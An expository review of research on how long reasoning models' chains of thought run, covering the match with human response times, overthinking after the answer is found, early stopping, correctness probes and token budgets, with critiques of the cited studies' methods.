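One measure of a problem's difficulty is how long people take to solve it. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared this time with the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought on the same questions. The version published in *PNAS* covered seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and visual puzzles. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give its main figures for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between the number of tokens and human response time averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across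 the averages of the seven tasks.

The lower correlation, 0.57, is more informative. The higher one is based on seven points, and the tasks range from short sums to elaborate grid puzzles, so almost any sensible measure of effort would rank them in roughly the right order. Among questions of one kind, human response times account for about a third of the variation in chain length, which is a real but loose connection.

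Three critical letters followed in *PNAS* in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues answered each of them. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without working in similar ways. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity still needs explaining. As Hu and Wang describe it, the claim is about what the problems demand of any reasoner and leaves open which steps each one takes. Y. Hu suggested that the chain of thought may only steer the text that follows, without recording the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues answered that a chain can measure how much thinking a problem takes without being a faithful record of that thinking, much as people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning can be incomplete. Both letters are about how human-like the models are, and neither casts doubt on the finding that the models write more on problems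 that take people longer.

The remaining letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that finding. Vankov and colleagues varied how much gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote on six of the tasks, at one extreme removing the chain of thought altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They also compared sums of one-digit and two-digit numbers, using 12 problems. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same amount for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and now reproduce this pattern without making use of the extra computation.

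The accuracy result shows that the chains were largely unnecessary on those five tasks, but it doesn't rule out that their length tracks difficulty. By the standard of the value of computation, a model should write almost nothing on a question it can answer correctly without a chain, however hard people find it. Yet on each of the six tasks Hu and Wang tested, gpt-oss-120b wrote more on the questions that took people longer, even where there was almost nothing to gain. This makes it harder to interpret the correlation as a sign of well-judged effort.

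It is harder to tell whether imitation explains the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on worked examples as well as by reinforcement learning, so it could have learned the link between difficulty and length from them. But in an earlier study cited by Hu and Wang, models that had learned to reason only by imitating a reasoning model's chains produced chains whose lengths matched human response times much less well than the original model's did, with an average correlation of 0.34 against 0.64. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough, the imitators should have kept more of the match. However, the weaker match may be a side effect of the imitators being worse than the original in other ways.

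Hu and Wang tested gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort to see whether the setting changed how closely token counts followed human response times. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and their average was nearly the same at all three settings. Hu and Wang conclude that training had already fixed how the models distribute their effort over problems, and that the setting only sets an upper limit.

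The experiment can't support much of that conclusion, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they produced practically the same number of tokens at the high setting as at the low one. Hu and Wang say in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative in that case. Their statistical tests, which had only 12 pairs of correlations, were also inconclusive. The experiment does confirm the basic correlation in two more models, but it provides little evidence about how the match would hold up if a model wrote far more or far less. The same weakness affects Vankov and colleagues' comparison of effort settings, but not their strongest condition, in which the model wrote no chain at all.

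Hu and Wang have better evidence on arithmetic. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carrying versus carrying, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. The harder problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were the same 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that hardly differed, so the total overstates the evidence. Still, the harder problems took more tokens in all 16 comparisons at the low setting.

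This doesn't necessarily contradict the letter. Hu and Wang's count records only the direction of each difference, so it would be the same even if people took much longer on two-digit sums and the model wrote only slightly more. The results on carrying are more informative. People were slower on sums that required carrying when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. Gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern, and gpt-oss-20b showed it less clearly. A general habit of writing more on hard-looking questions would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern.

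### When the puzzle stays the same

Chains of thought tend to be longer on problems that people find harder. A correlation across problems can't show which attempts account for the extra length, as the table of illustrative numbers demonstrates. In the table, the person's times are in minutes, the model's lengths are in thousands of tokens, and half of all attempts succeed.

| Puzzle | Person: solved | Person: failed | Person: average | Model: solved | Model: failed | Model: average |
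|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The person and the model have identical average thinking times, but the person spends longest on attempts that succeed, while the model spends longest on attempts that fail. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang looked for this kind of difference in the data that de Varda and colleagues released. The main comparison uses H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and fills in a new grid. People made 4,091 attempts at these puzzles. For the five reasoning models with enough data to compare right and wrong answers, the correlation between chain length and human time ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. This is well below the average of 0.57 that de Varda and colleagues found, but clearly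 above zero. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate chain of thought, had a correlation of −0.05.

Because hard puzzles both take longer and fail more often, pooling all attempts nearly hides the difference that Wang was looking for in people. Their failed attempts were on average only 0.10 standard deviations shorter than their successful ones. Wang therefore held the puzzle fixed with a regression:

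$$\log t = \alpha + \beta c + \beta_{\text{LRM}}\,(c \times \text{LRM}) + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the length of an attempt, in seconds for people and tokens for models. $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and LRM is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a person. $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ is a constant for each puzzle that accounts for how long it generally takes, and $\delta_{\text{agent}}$ does the same for each model's usual length. $\alpha$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta$ measures how much longer people's successful attempts are than failed attempts at the same puzzle, and $\beta_{\text{LRM}}$ measures how far models depart from that pattern.

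The estimate of $\beta_{\text{LRM}}$ is −0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since the scale is logarithmic, the ratio of the length of successful attempts to that of failed ones is about half as large for the models as for people. When Wang fitted the two groups separately, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 31% longer than their successful ones.

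In the action records, the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people seem to have given up early, while others worked hard and still got it wrong. Adjusting for the number of actions cut the human difference by about half. Wang interprets the pattern as selective persistence, in which people continue when progress seems possible and stop when it doesn't. Part of the pattern could also arise because filling in a correct grid takes time, which people who give up don't spend. The data don't identify the participants, so the long successful attempts may also have come from abler or more motivated people.

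The main limit on the model side is that each model answered each puzzle only once. The finding that failures are longer therefore rests on comparing different models on the same puzzle. Suppose a puzzle suits DeepSeek-R1, which solves it in a short chain, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, writes a long chain and gets it wrong. The regression controls only for difficulty that the models share, so QwQ-32B's long failure may only reflect the familiar tendency of models to write more when they find a puzzle hard. Having one model attempt the same puzzle several times would show whether its failures are longer than its successes.

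There were also few successes to compare. QwQ-32B solved 20 of the 400 puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 of the 298 for which it gave a usable answer. The sample covers six open-weight models, and two had too little usable data on these puzzles to draw conclusions about them individually.

Wang repeated the analysis on two other tasks. In INTUIT, the solver reads short descriptions of physical or social situations and judges what caused what. The result went in the same direction but was smaller ($\beta_{\text{LRM}}$ = −0.41), and the difference between people's successful and failed attempts could have been due to chance. The other task, Cortes, tests reasoning about relations between things and gave mixed results. When Wang analysed the models alone, their successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, as people's were. But in a joint analysis of people and models on the 58 questions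 both had answered, the models' failed attempts were longer.

The result reverses because the puzzle constants differ between the two analyses. In the joint analysis, people supply nearly all of the data, so the constants mostly reflect how long each question takes a person. In the separate analysis, they reflect how long it takes a model. The Cortes result adds little to the case for a difference between people and models, because its sign depends on which analysis is used and each model made only five to eight errors on the task.

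On Cortes, DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers were also longer than its correct ones, by 1.41 standard deviations. That is well within the range of the reasoning models, although the comparison doesn't hold the question fixed. So long errors aren't limited to models that write a chain of thought, and training models to write one may not cause the pattern.

Wang also examined the long failures by comparing right and wrong attempts of equal length. On the visual puzzles, wrong attempts had about 0.43 more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", per thousand characters. On Cortes, wrong attempts repeated themselves more. Hedging is expected when a model has difficulty with a problem, so it doesn't show that continuing was a mistake. Repetition looks worse, since going over the same words seems less likely to change the answer.

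Even if it were well established that models' failed attempts are longer, that would not show that models persist too long, because a long attempt that fails may still have been worth making. To test whether they do, Wang proposes having one model attempt the same puzzle many times with randomly assigned token budgets, and measuring how its chance of success changes with the budget. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they plotted accuracy against budget, but only for 60 problems combined.

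### A change of method

A model can also respond to a harder problem by working differently. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, built a task to detect this. The model sees a series of trials, each listing the values of several candidate variables and an outcome, all either 0 or 1. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a logical rule such as AND, and the model has to find out which two. Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 problems, with ten rules and between 3 and 16 candidates, so the number of possible pairs ranges from 3 to 120.

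The model can test the pairs one at a time against the trials, or it can go through the trials one at a time and eliminate every pair that conflicts with them. Suppose the rule is AND, and eight of the 16 candidates have the value 1 in a trial whose outcome is 1. Both members of the right pair must be among those eight, so this trial reduces the 120 possible pairs to 28. To test pairs, the model only has to keep track of one at a time, while to eliminate them it has to keep track of all those that remain.

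Hu and colleagues used another language model to classify the method in each answer, after checking that it agreed with human labels 86% of the time. With three candidates, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 mostly tested pairs. As the number of candidates grew, both used elimination more often. Answer length also increased roughly linearly with the number of candidates and the number of trials.

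The switch is a fairly loose tendency, and the size of a problem is a poor guide to which method a particular answer will use. Hu and colleagues tried to predict the method from the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction. The best prediction had a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means that the predictors don't help and values near 1 mean that they predict the method almost perfectly. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147, so nearly all of the predictive power came from the size of the problem.

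Elimination was less common when the rule was XOR, under which the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1. DeepSeek-R1 moved towards elimination only moderately on these problems, and Qwen3 hardly at all. Hu and colleagues consider this an efficient choice, because they think XOR trials rule out less and so leave a long list to maintain. The list is long, but in the example with 16 candidates an XOR trial rules out more pairs on average than an AND trial. An XOR trial leaves either 64 or 56 of the 120 pairs, while an AND trial leaves 28 if the outcome is 1 and 92 if it is 0. If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, the average is about 60 pairs left for XOR and 77 for AND. Elimination would still be harder to carry out with XOR, which would be a sensible reason to avoid it. An AND trial with outcome 1 removes eight variables at once, whereas an XOR trial rules out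 only particular combinations of variables, which the model has to list.

This task requires a chain of thought, unlike most of the tasks in the *PNAS* exchange. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer directly, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the number of candidates grew. Its accuracy was much higher when it could write out its reasoning, but declined as the XOR problems grew. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed close to perfect under every rule.

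The ordinary instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3 and the standard version of Qwen3, also switched from testing pairs to eliminating them, so the switch doesn't require the reinforcement learning that produces long chains. Reinforcement learning may still play a part, since DeepSeek-V3 also had some during its training, according to DeepSeek's supplement. But the models may simply have learned from written solutions, whose writers had reason to use elimination when there were many possibilities. Hu and colleagues describe the switch as weighing benefits against the computation required, but their data are also consistent with a habit of matching the method to the kind of problem.

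### Problems beyond the model's reach

In all of this work, models write more as problems get harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported that this trend eventually reverses. They gave reasoning models puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose complexity they could raise step by step. The models' chains of thought grew longer at first, but began to shrink near the complexity at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the collapse as a limit on how far this kind of reasoning can go.

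Critics replied that the test itself caused the collapse, because the models had to do everything in text and without tools. In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten discs require 1,023 moves, and each further disc roughly doubles the number. A model could understand the method and still make a mistake writing out the moves. This is a good objection to reading the collapse as a failure to reason, but it does less to account for the shrinking chains, which need explaining whatever caused the errors.

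The best policy on a problem a model cannot solve is to stop at once, so shorter chains on the most complex puzzles are not in themselves a fault. They are odd, though, because an outcome reward alone does not train a model to stop early. The chains may be shorter for another reason. For example, a model might describe the general method and leave out the individual moves.

Wang's data offer a partial check, because they include puzzles that the models failed. Wang estimates that the models wrote chains about 3.4 times as long for a puzzle that none of them solved as for one that all of them solved. The same comparison for people gives a factor of about 1.7. The models therefore don't appear to give up on puzzles they can't solve, but the estimate assumes a steady trend from the easiest puzzles to the hardest, so it could miss a drop in length among the very hardest. The problems that Hu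 and colleagues used don't help here, because DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly all of them, and DeepSeek's own curve leaves out the problems its model never solved. The evidence that harder problems get longer chains is therefore strongest for problems that a model can sometimes solve. For problems beyond a model's ability, the visual puzzles suggest that models keep writing, while the Tower of Hanoi suggests that they stop early. The difference may depend on whether a puzzle's solution is hard to find or just takes many steps to carry out.

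## Why do models keep thinking after they have the answer?

Reasoning models often reach the right answer well before they stop writing. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this. When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, gave the answer within 39 tokens and then solved the problem another 12 times, writing 901 tokens in all. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, set up an equation, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. On average, reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens on this question as ordinary language models did.

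Chen and colleagues had another language model split QwQ-32B-Preview's responses into solutions, each a stretch of the response that states an answer. A later revision of their paper added DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from ASDIV (elementary-school word problems), GSM8K and MATH500. In over 92% of the responses that contained a right answer, the first solution already had it, and that solution generally took up less than 60% of the response's tokens.

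Their measure of outcome efficiency is the share of tokens that a model needs to reach its first right answer:

$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k\,\frac{F_k}{L_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $L_k$ is the length of response $k$ in tokens, and $F_k$ is the number of tokens up to the first right answer. The term $r_k$ is 1 if any solution in the response is right and 0 otherwise. For "2 plus 3" the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%. Across full test sets, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 41.9% on ASDIV and 52.3% on MATH500, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.9% and 51.0%. A response with no right answer counts as zero, so the measure also depends on accuracy, but both models solved at least 93% of these problems, so failures lower the scores only a little.

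A second measure treats tokens as useful if they belong to a solution that uses a new method. The 13 solutions to "2 plus 3" used seven methods, which raises the useful share to 36%. Across the test sets, the second solution often repeated the method of the first.

Total tokens rose with difficulty in this study, as in the work on human response times, but the number of solutions fell. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Total tokens can still rise because a single solution to a hard problem is much longer. Dividing the published averages gives about 210 tokens per solution for QwQ-32B-Preview on the easier ASDIV and 750 on MATH500. Chain length can therefore track difficulty quite well even though the model repeats itself more on easy problems, where repetition is less needed.

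### Measurements on newer models

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) covers five reasoning models on five benchmarks. It asks for a trial answer at each step and finds the first one that matches the model's eventual answer. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after that point. This is close to what Chen and colleagues found, but the measure is slightly different, since the eventual answer may be wrong. A first match also doesn't mean the model had settled. It might have moved to another answer and come back, and everything after the first match would still be counted as redundant.

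*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) handles this better because it estimates the chance of success at each point along a chain by sampling 16 answers. In six models, early steps raised that chance more often than they lowered it. Later steps mostly left it unchanged, and the ratio of decreases to increases grew.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to simple questions with thinking switched on and off. The largest Qwen3 model answered 97.4% of first-grade word problems correctly without thinking, in 47 words on average. With thinking, it got all of them right, in 320 words. On GSM8K, thinking raised accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5% and length from 118 words to 1,022. On the paper's hardest date calculations, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 45.4% and length from 324 words to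 3,336.

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues seem too harsh in regarding further thinking on the harder date problems as pure overthinking on the grounds that accuracy levels off at about half. A gain of 37 points for 3,000 extra words is far above the illustrative minimum of three points per thousand tokens used earlier. The last thousand words may well have added nothing, but an average over the whole chain can't show that. Their proposed definition, that thinking becomes overthinking once its marginal return falls below a threshold, would settle the question and is essentially the one-step rule.

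How much models write after reaching the answer varies with the kind of task. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that models seldom wrote much after first stating the right answer to a graph problem. Perhaps this is because the answer emerges only at the end of a long procedure, which leaves less that the model can easily repeat. The models did spend a substantial part of their chains of thought checking earlier work.

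Reasoning models seem to check their work and express doubt more often than ordinary models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the two kinds of model across seven families. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of their responses, compared with 3–15% for the ordinary models. The gap was similar for expressions of uncertainty, but the behaviour that the paper labels confidence calibration was about equally common in both groups.

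### When a check is worth making

Outcome efficiency counts every token after the first correct answer as waste, but the model had no answer key. If the first answer had a fair chance of being wrong, checking it was reasonable even when the check only confirmed it. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) also marks the first correct answer in each chain, but explicitly does not assume that everything after it is redundant.

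Suppose, for illustration, that a first answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that each check uses 300 tokens and fixes half of the remaining errors. If the penalty for length is 0.03 per thousand tokens, a check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.009.

| Check | Chance of error beforehand | Gain from the check | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes |
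| Second | 0.05 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Third | 0.025 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.0125 | 0.006 | No |
| Fifth | 0.006 | 0.003 | No |

The fifth check provides only a third of the benefit needed to justify it. For "2 plus 3", where the chance of error might be one in ten thousand, even the first check isn't worth doing.

The table overstates the gain from later checks because it is calculated as if each check were as good at finding errors as the last. A check that repeats the original method will probably miss the same mistake. If the second check caught only a tenth of the remaining errors, it would raise the chance of success by 0.005 and would not be worth making. Checks can also introduce errors. If each one turns a right answer into a wrong one 1% of the time, checking an answer that is already more than about 98% likely to be right lowers the chance of success, even if token use doesn't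 matter.

Chen and colleagues' figure of 92% means that up to 8% of the responses containing a right answer did not have it in the first solution. A model that always stopped after its first solution would have missed those answers. Chen and colleagues' attempts to shorten the model's answers give a rough idea of how much later solutions help. They trained one copy of QwQ-32B-Preview to stop at its first right solution and another to add one more solution that reached the right answer.

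| Version of QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first right solution | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| Adds one more right solution | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Original | 93.0% | 2,408 |

The extra solution added 1.8 percentage points of accuracy for about 315 tokens, well above the gain needed to justify them in the illustrative example. The original model's remaining tokens, almost 1,100, added only 0.2 points, which would be too little even if a right answer were worth ten times as much. These figures are only a guide, because the gains represent nine problems and one problem out of 500, and training also changes a model in other ways. But they are consistent with the illustrative table, where one check can be worth its tokens when several are not.

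A low rate of error detection doesn't by itself show that self-checking is wasteful. In the graph problems, fewer than 30% of self-checks detected an earlier error in most cases. The study calls this strikingly low, but it counts a check of correct work as ineffective. If even 10% of checks found a mistake and the model then fixed it, each check would add an average of 0.10 to the reward, far more than using 300 tokens would subtract. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) says that self-checks mostly confirm answers and rarely change them. Whether that is wasteful depends on how rare the changes are and how many tokens each check takes.

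### Thinking that loses the answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call extra thinking verbose overthinking if it keeps a right answer and only wastes tokens, and harmful overthinking if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. They cut off each chain of thought after every step, added a sentence saying that the answer had been found, and recorded what the model answered. A chain counts as harmful if the model gave the right answer at any of these points but the wrong one at the end.

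Most of their tests used models that reason about images, but they also tested two on text. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full chain | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

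Qwen3 would have scored 91.7% on the AIME if each chain of thought had stopped at its first right answer. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that models are limited by how well they reason and also by their inability to stop at the right time.

The harmful rate probably overstates the problem by a wide margin. Only someone with the answer key could stop at the first right answer, and the method credits any answer that was right for a moment. Someone guessing blindly among four options would hit the right one at least once in five guesses 76% of the time, and Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged about 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in the image tests, the harmful rate was higher for questions without answer options (0.24 against 0.11), where lucky guesses are less likely. This rules out pure luck as the main cause, but the model could still be hesitating between two plausible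 candidates. It would then be right at some point on nearly every such question without ever having grounds for more than even odds.

Caldarella and colleagues tested a simple early-stopping rule that ended image-reasoning chains once the answer had stayed the same for two steps. Average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Presumably the rule stopped some chains that had lost a right answer and would have recovered it later.

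The harm can be estimated more fairly by choosing the stopping points without looking at how each chain ends. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They took all 379 measured points on MATH-500 at which the model had the right answer and compared stopping there with continuing. Continuing reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2), and a few problems accounted for most of the loss.

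So a right answer is fairly stable, at least in this small model on this test. The 3.6-point drop covers only cases where the model already had the right answer, so accuracy could only fall. It leaves out wrong answers, which further thinking might correct, and a model deciding whether to continue doesn't know whether its answer is right.

### Long chains and hard problems

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as thinking gets longer. In one, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with several irrelevant sentences about probabilities. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it thought for longer. It often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant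 numbers.

They varied length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for more or less thinking, using a token budget and phrases such as "think harder". In the natural version, they let the model choose the length, sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and computed the accuracy at each rank. Each rank contains every question once, so the ranks with longer responses don't have harder questions.

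Yet a response may be long because it has gone wrong. A model that gets confused in one of its five attempts will probably write more in that attempt, and cutting it short would not necessarily make the answer correct. On the fruit questions with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but it did not fall this way in the controlled version. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy also fell consistently from the shortest attempts to the longest when models chose their own length, but for several models it followed no clear pattern in the controlled version. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking errors when they choose how long to think. An equally good explanation is that failing attempts run long, which would also fit the long failures in the visual-puzzle data.

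Claude Opus 4's decline on the fruit questions is stronger evidence, because it appeared in both versions. Asking for more thinking did lower accuracy there, although a request to think harder may also suggest that the question is a trick. Similarly, when Gema and colleagues worded a trivial question to resemble a famous paradox, models tried to apply the paradox's elaborate solution. Adding distractors then improved o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

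The harm from longer thinking depends heavily on the task and the model. Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic sets. o3 became more accurate when asked to think longer about questions that contained distracting computer code instead of distracting probabilities. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports "negative" scaling on questions that depend on factual knowledge, which makes sense if reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks.

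Comparisons across different questions are the least reliable. In a hypothetical example, 100 chains are still running at 2,000 tokens. Sixty are on easy problems, and 57 of those have the right answer. The other 40 are on hard problems, and 12 of those have the right answer, so accuracy is 69%. By 8,000 tokens the easy chains have finished, and 16 of the 40 hard chains have the right answer. Accuracy among the running chains has dropped to 40%, even if no chain lost a right answer.

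Zhou, Rong and Lin show how to separate any curve of accuracy against budget into these two effects, the change in answers within chains and the change in which chains are still running. They applied this to six reasoning models on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, with budgets up to 16,384 tokens. Wherever accuracy fell, it fell because of the change in which chains were still running, while the answers within those chains stayed the same or improved.

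This undercuts a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, whose AIME accuracy curve appeared earlier. To show that forced budgets hadn't caused the dip in that curve, they looked at responses that were long without a forced budget. Accuracy fell from 54.2% for responses of 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% for those of 12,000–16,000. But the longest of these responses are presumably on the hardest problems, so we would expect this fall even if longer thinking always helped.

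The paper's counts of answers turning from right to wrong are a worse problem, because they contradict its accuracy figures. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, it reports 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 correct answers. But the model had only about 33 of the 60 problems right at 12,000 tokens, and its reported accuracy fell by just 0.9 points. The counts can't mean what the paper says, which is another reason to be cautious about the dip.

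### Signals of correctness inside the model

A model without an answer key could stop sooner if it had another sign that its answer was right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for one in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. They divided chains of thought into chunks that each ended in an intermediate answer, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. They trained a probe, a very small network, to predict those marks from the activations at the end of each chunk.

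For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time. The scores were also reasonably well calibrated: answers scored at 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems worked well on similar ones. But their probabilities were badly off on the harder AIME problems, and a probe trained on GSM8K did little better than chance on logic questions. The activations may therefore contain several task-specific signs of correctness rather than a general one.

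Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end chains early, stopping the same 8-billion-parameter model as soon as an intermediate answer scored above a threshold.

| Stopping rule on MATH | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Model stops by itself | 88.6% | – |
| Stop when the score exceeds 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop when the score exceeds 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was much worse, with about 82.5% accuracy at a length where the probe reached 87.4%.

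This experiment partly answers the hindsight objection. The probe used only information available at the time and still removed about a fifth of the tokens without reducing accuracy, so at least that much of the thinking was avoidable for this model on these problems. A fifth is well below the 41–52% that comes after the eventual answer first appears in other models, so perhaps half or more of the thinking that looks redundant in hindsight is hard to identify in advance, at least for this probe.

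The title says that reasoning models know when they're right, which goes further than the evidence. Someone with thousands of marked answers can train a probe to extract information from the model about whether an answer is right. That doesn't show that the model uses this information in its own computations, or that it could act on it without further training.

Training on an outcome reward alone also doesn't favour stopping once an answer is probably right. Five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues probed were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains, so they would have copied its tendency to continue after reaching an answer. The length shift described earlier could produce the same tendency on easy questions.

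As noted earlier, confidence in the current answer isn't enough to decide when to stop. Write $c_t$ for the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now, and $v_t$ for the chance that its final answer will be right if it carries on. Zhou, Rong and Lin call these the commitment and the verdict. Leaving tokens aside, continuing to the end gains

$$v_t - c_t$$

on average. If $v_t$ is 0.7 and $c_t$ is 0.3, the model should continue, and if both are 0.7, it should stop. Some probes estimate only the verdict, and Zhou, Rong and Lin prove that this can't reveal whether continuing helps or hurts. A sound forecast of a fixed outcome has no predictable drift, because anyone who expected it to rise tomorrow should raise it today. The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained estimates only the commitment, whereas the stopping method of Ni and colleagues also takes future answers into account.

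### Questions that have no answer

When a question lacks a necessary fact, the best response is to say so and stop. For example, no amount of thinking can answer "A shirt costs $20 less than a jacket; how much is the shirt?" *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models and ordinary models on such questions. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens as they did on well-defined questions, and the extra text did not help them identify the missing fact. The ordinary models answered briefly and quickly pointed out what was missing.

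The reasoning models often wrote early on that something seemed to be missing. They then reread the question, guessed what the user meant, and raised the same doubt again. The relevant information is in the text here, so no probe is needed to find it. The hindsight objection is also weaker, because rereading a short question once or twice should be enough to show that a number is missing.

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers may explain this. If every training question has an answer, a model never earns a reward for saying there is none, but it sometimes earns one by continuing to look. Training would then reward persistence, which is the wrong policy for unanswerable questions. Adding such questions to the training set and rewarding the model for identifying them would test this explanation.

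## Can models divide limited thinking among several problems?

A model that works on one question at a time loses nothing by thinking longer, unless it is penalized for the tokens it uses. If it has to answer several questions from one token budget, thinking longer about one leaves fewer tokens for the rest. This makes a shared budget a better test of whether a model weighs the benefit of more thinking against the tokens it would use. When a model answers questions one at a time, either habit or judgment could make it think longer about hard ones. When questions share a budget, a model with good judgment would sometimes skip a hard question, which a habit of thinking longer about hard questions would not lead it to do. Experimenters can also vary a question's difficulty, point value and place in the list separately to see which of them affect how long the model thinks.

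The value-of-computation rule needs a penalty $\kappa$ for further thinking. For a single question, someone had to choose it. When the questions in an exam share a token budget, the budget determines $\kappa$, which is the number of points the same tokens would have earned on another question.

In the following illustrative exam, the model has 3,000 tokens, and an attempt earns nothing if the tokens run out before it is finished.

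| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Expected points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3,000 | 40% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 2,000 | 60% | 3.0 |

A model that answers the questions in order uses its whole budget on question 1 and can expect 2 points. If it splits the budget equally, each question gets 1,000 tokens, which is enough only for question 2, and the model can expect 3.6 points. If it chooses questions by value per token, it skips question 1, answers the other two, and can expect 9.6 points.

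The right choice depends on how many points each question is worth. If question 1 were worth 30 points, its value per thousand tokens would rise to 4.0, and the model should put the whole budget into it. But value per token is only a rule of thumb. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, it would favour question 2, for an expected 3.6 points, and leave too little for question 3, which alone would have brought an expected 6. A real model also isn't given the last three columns, so it has to estimate how many tokens each question needs and its chance of success.

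### One budget for the whole exam

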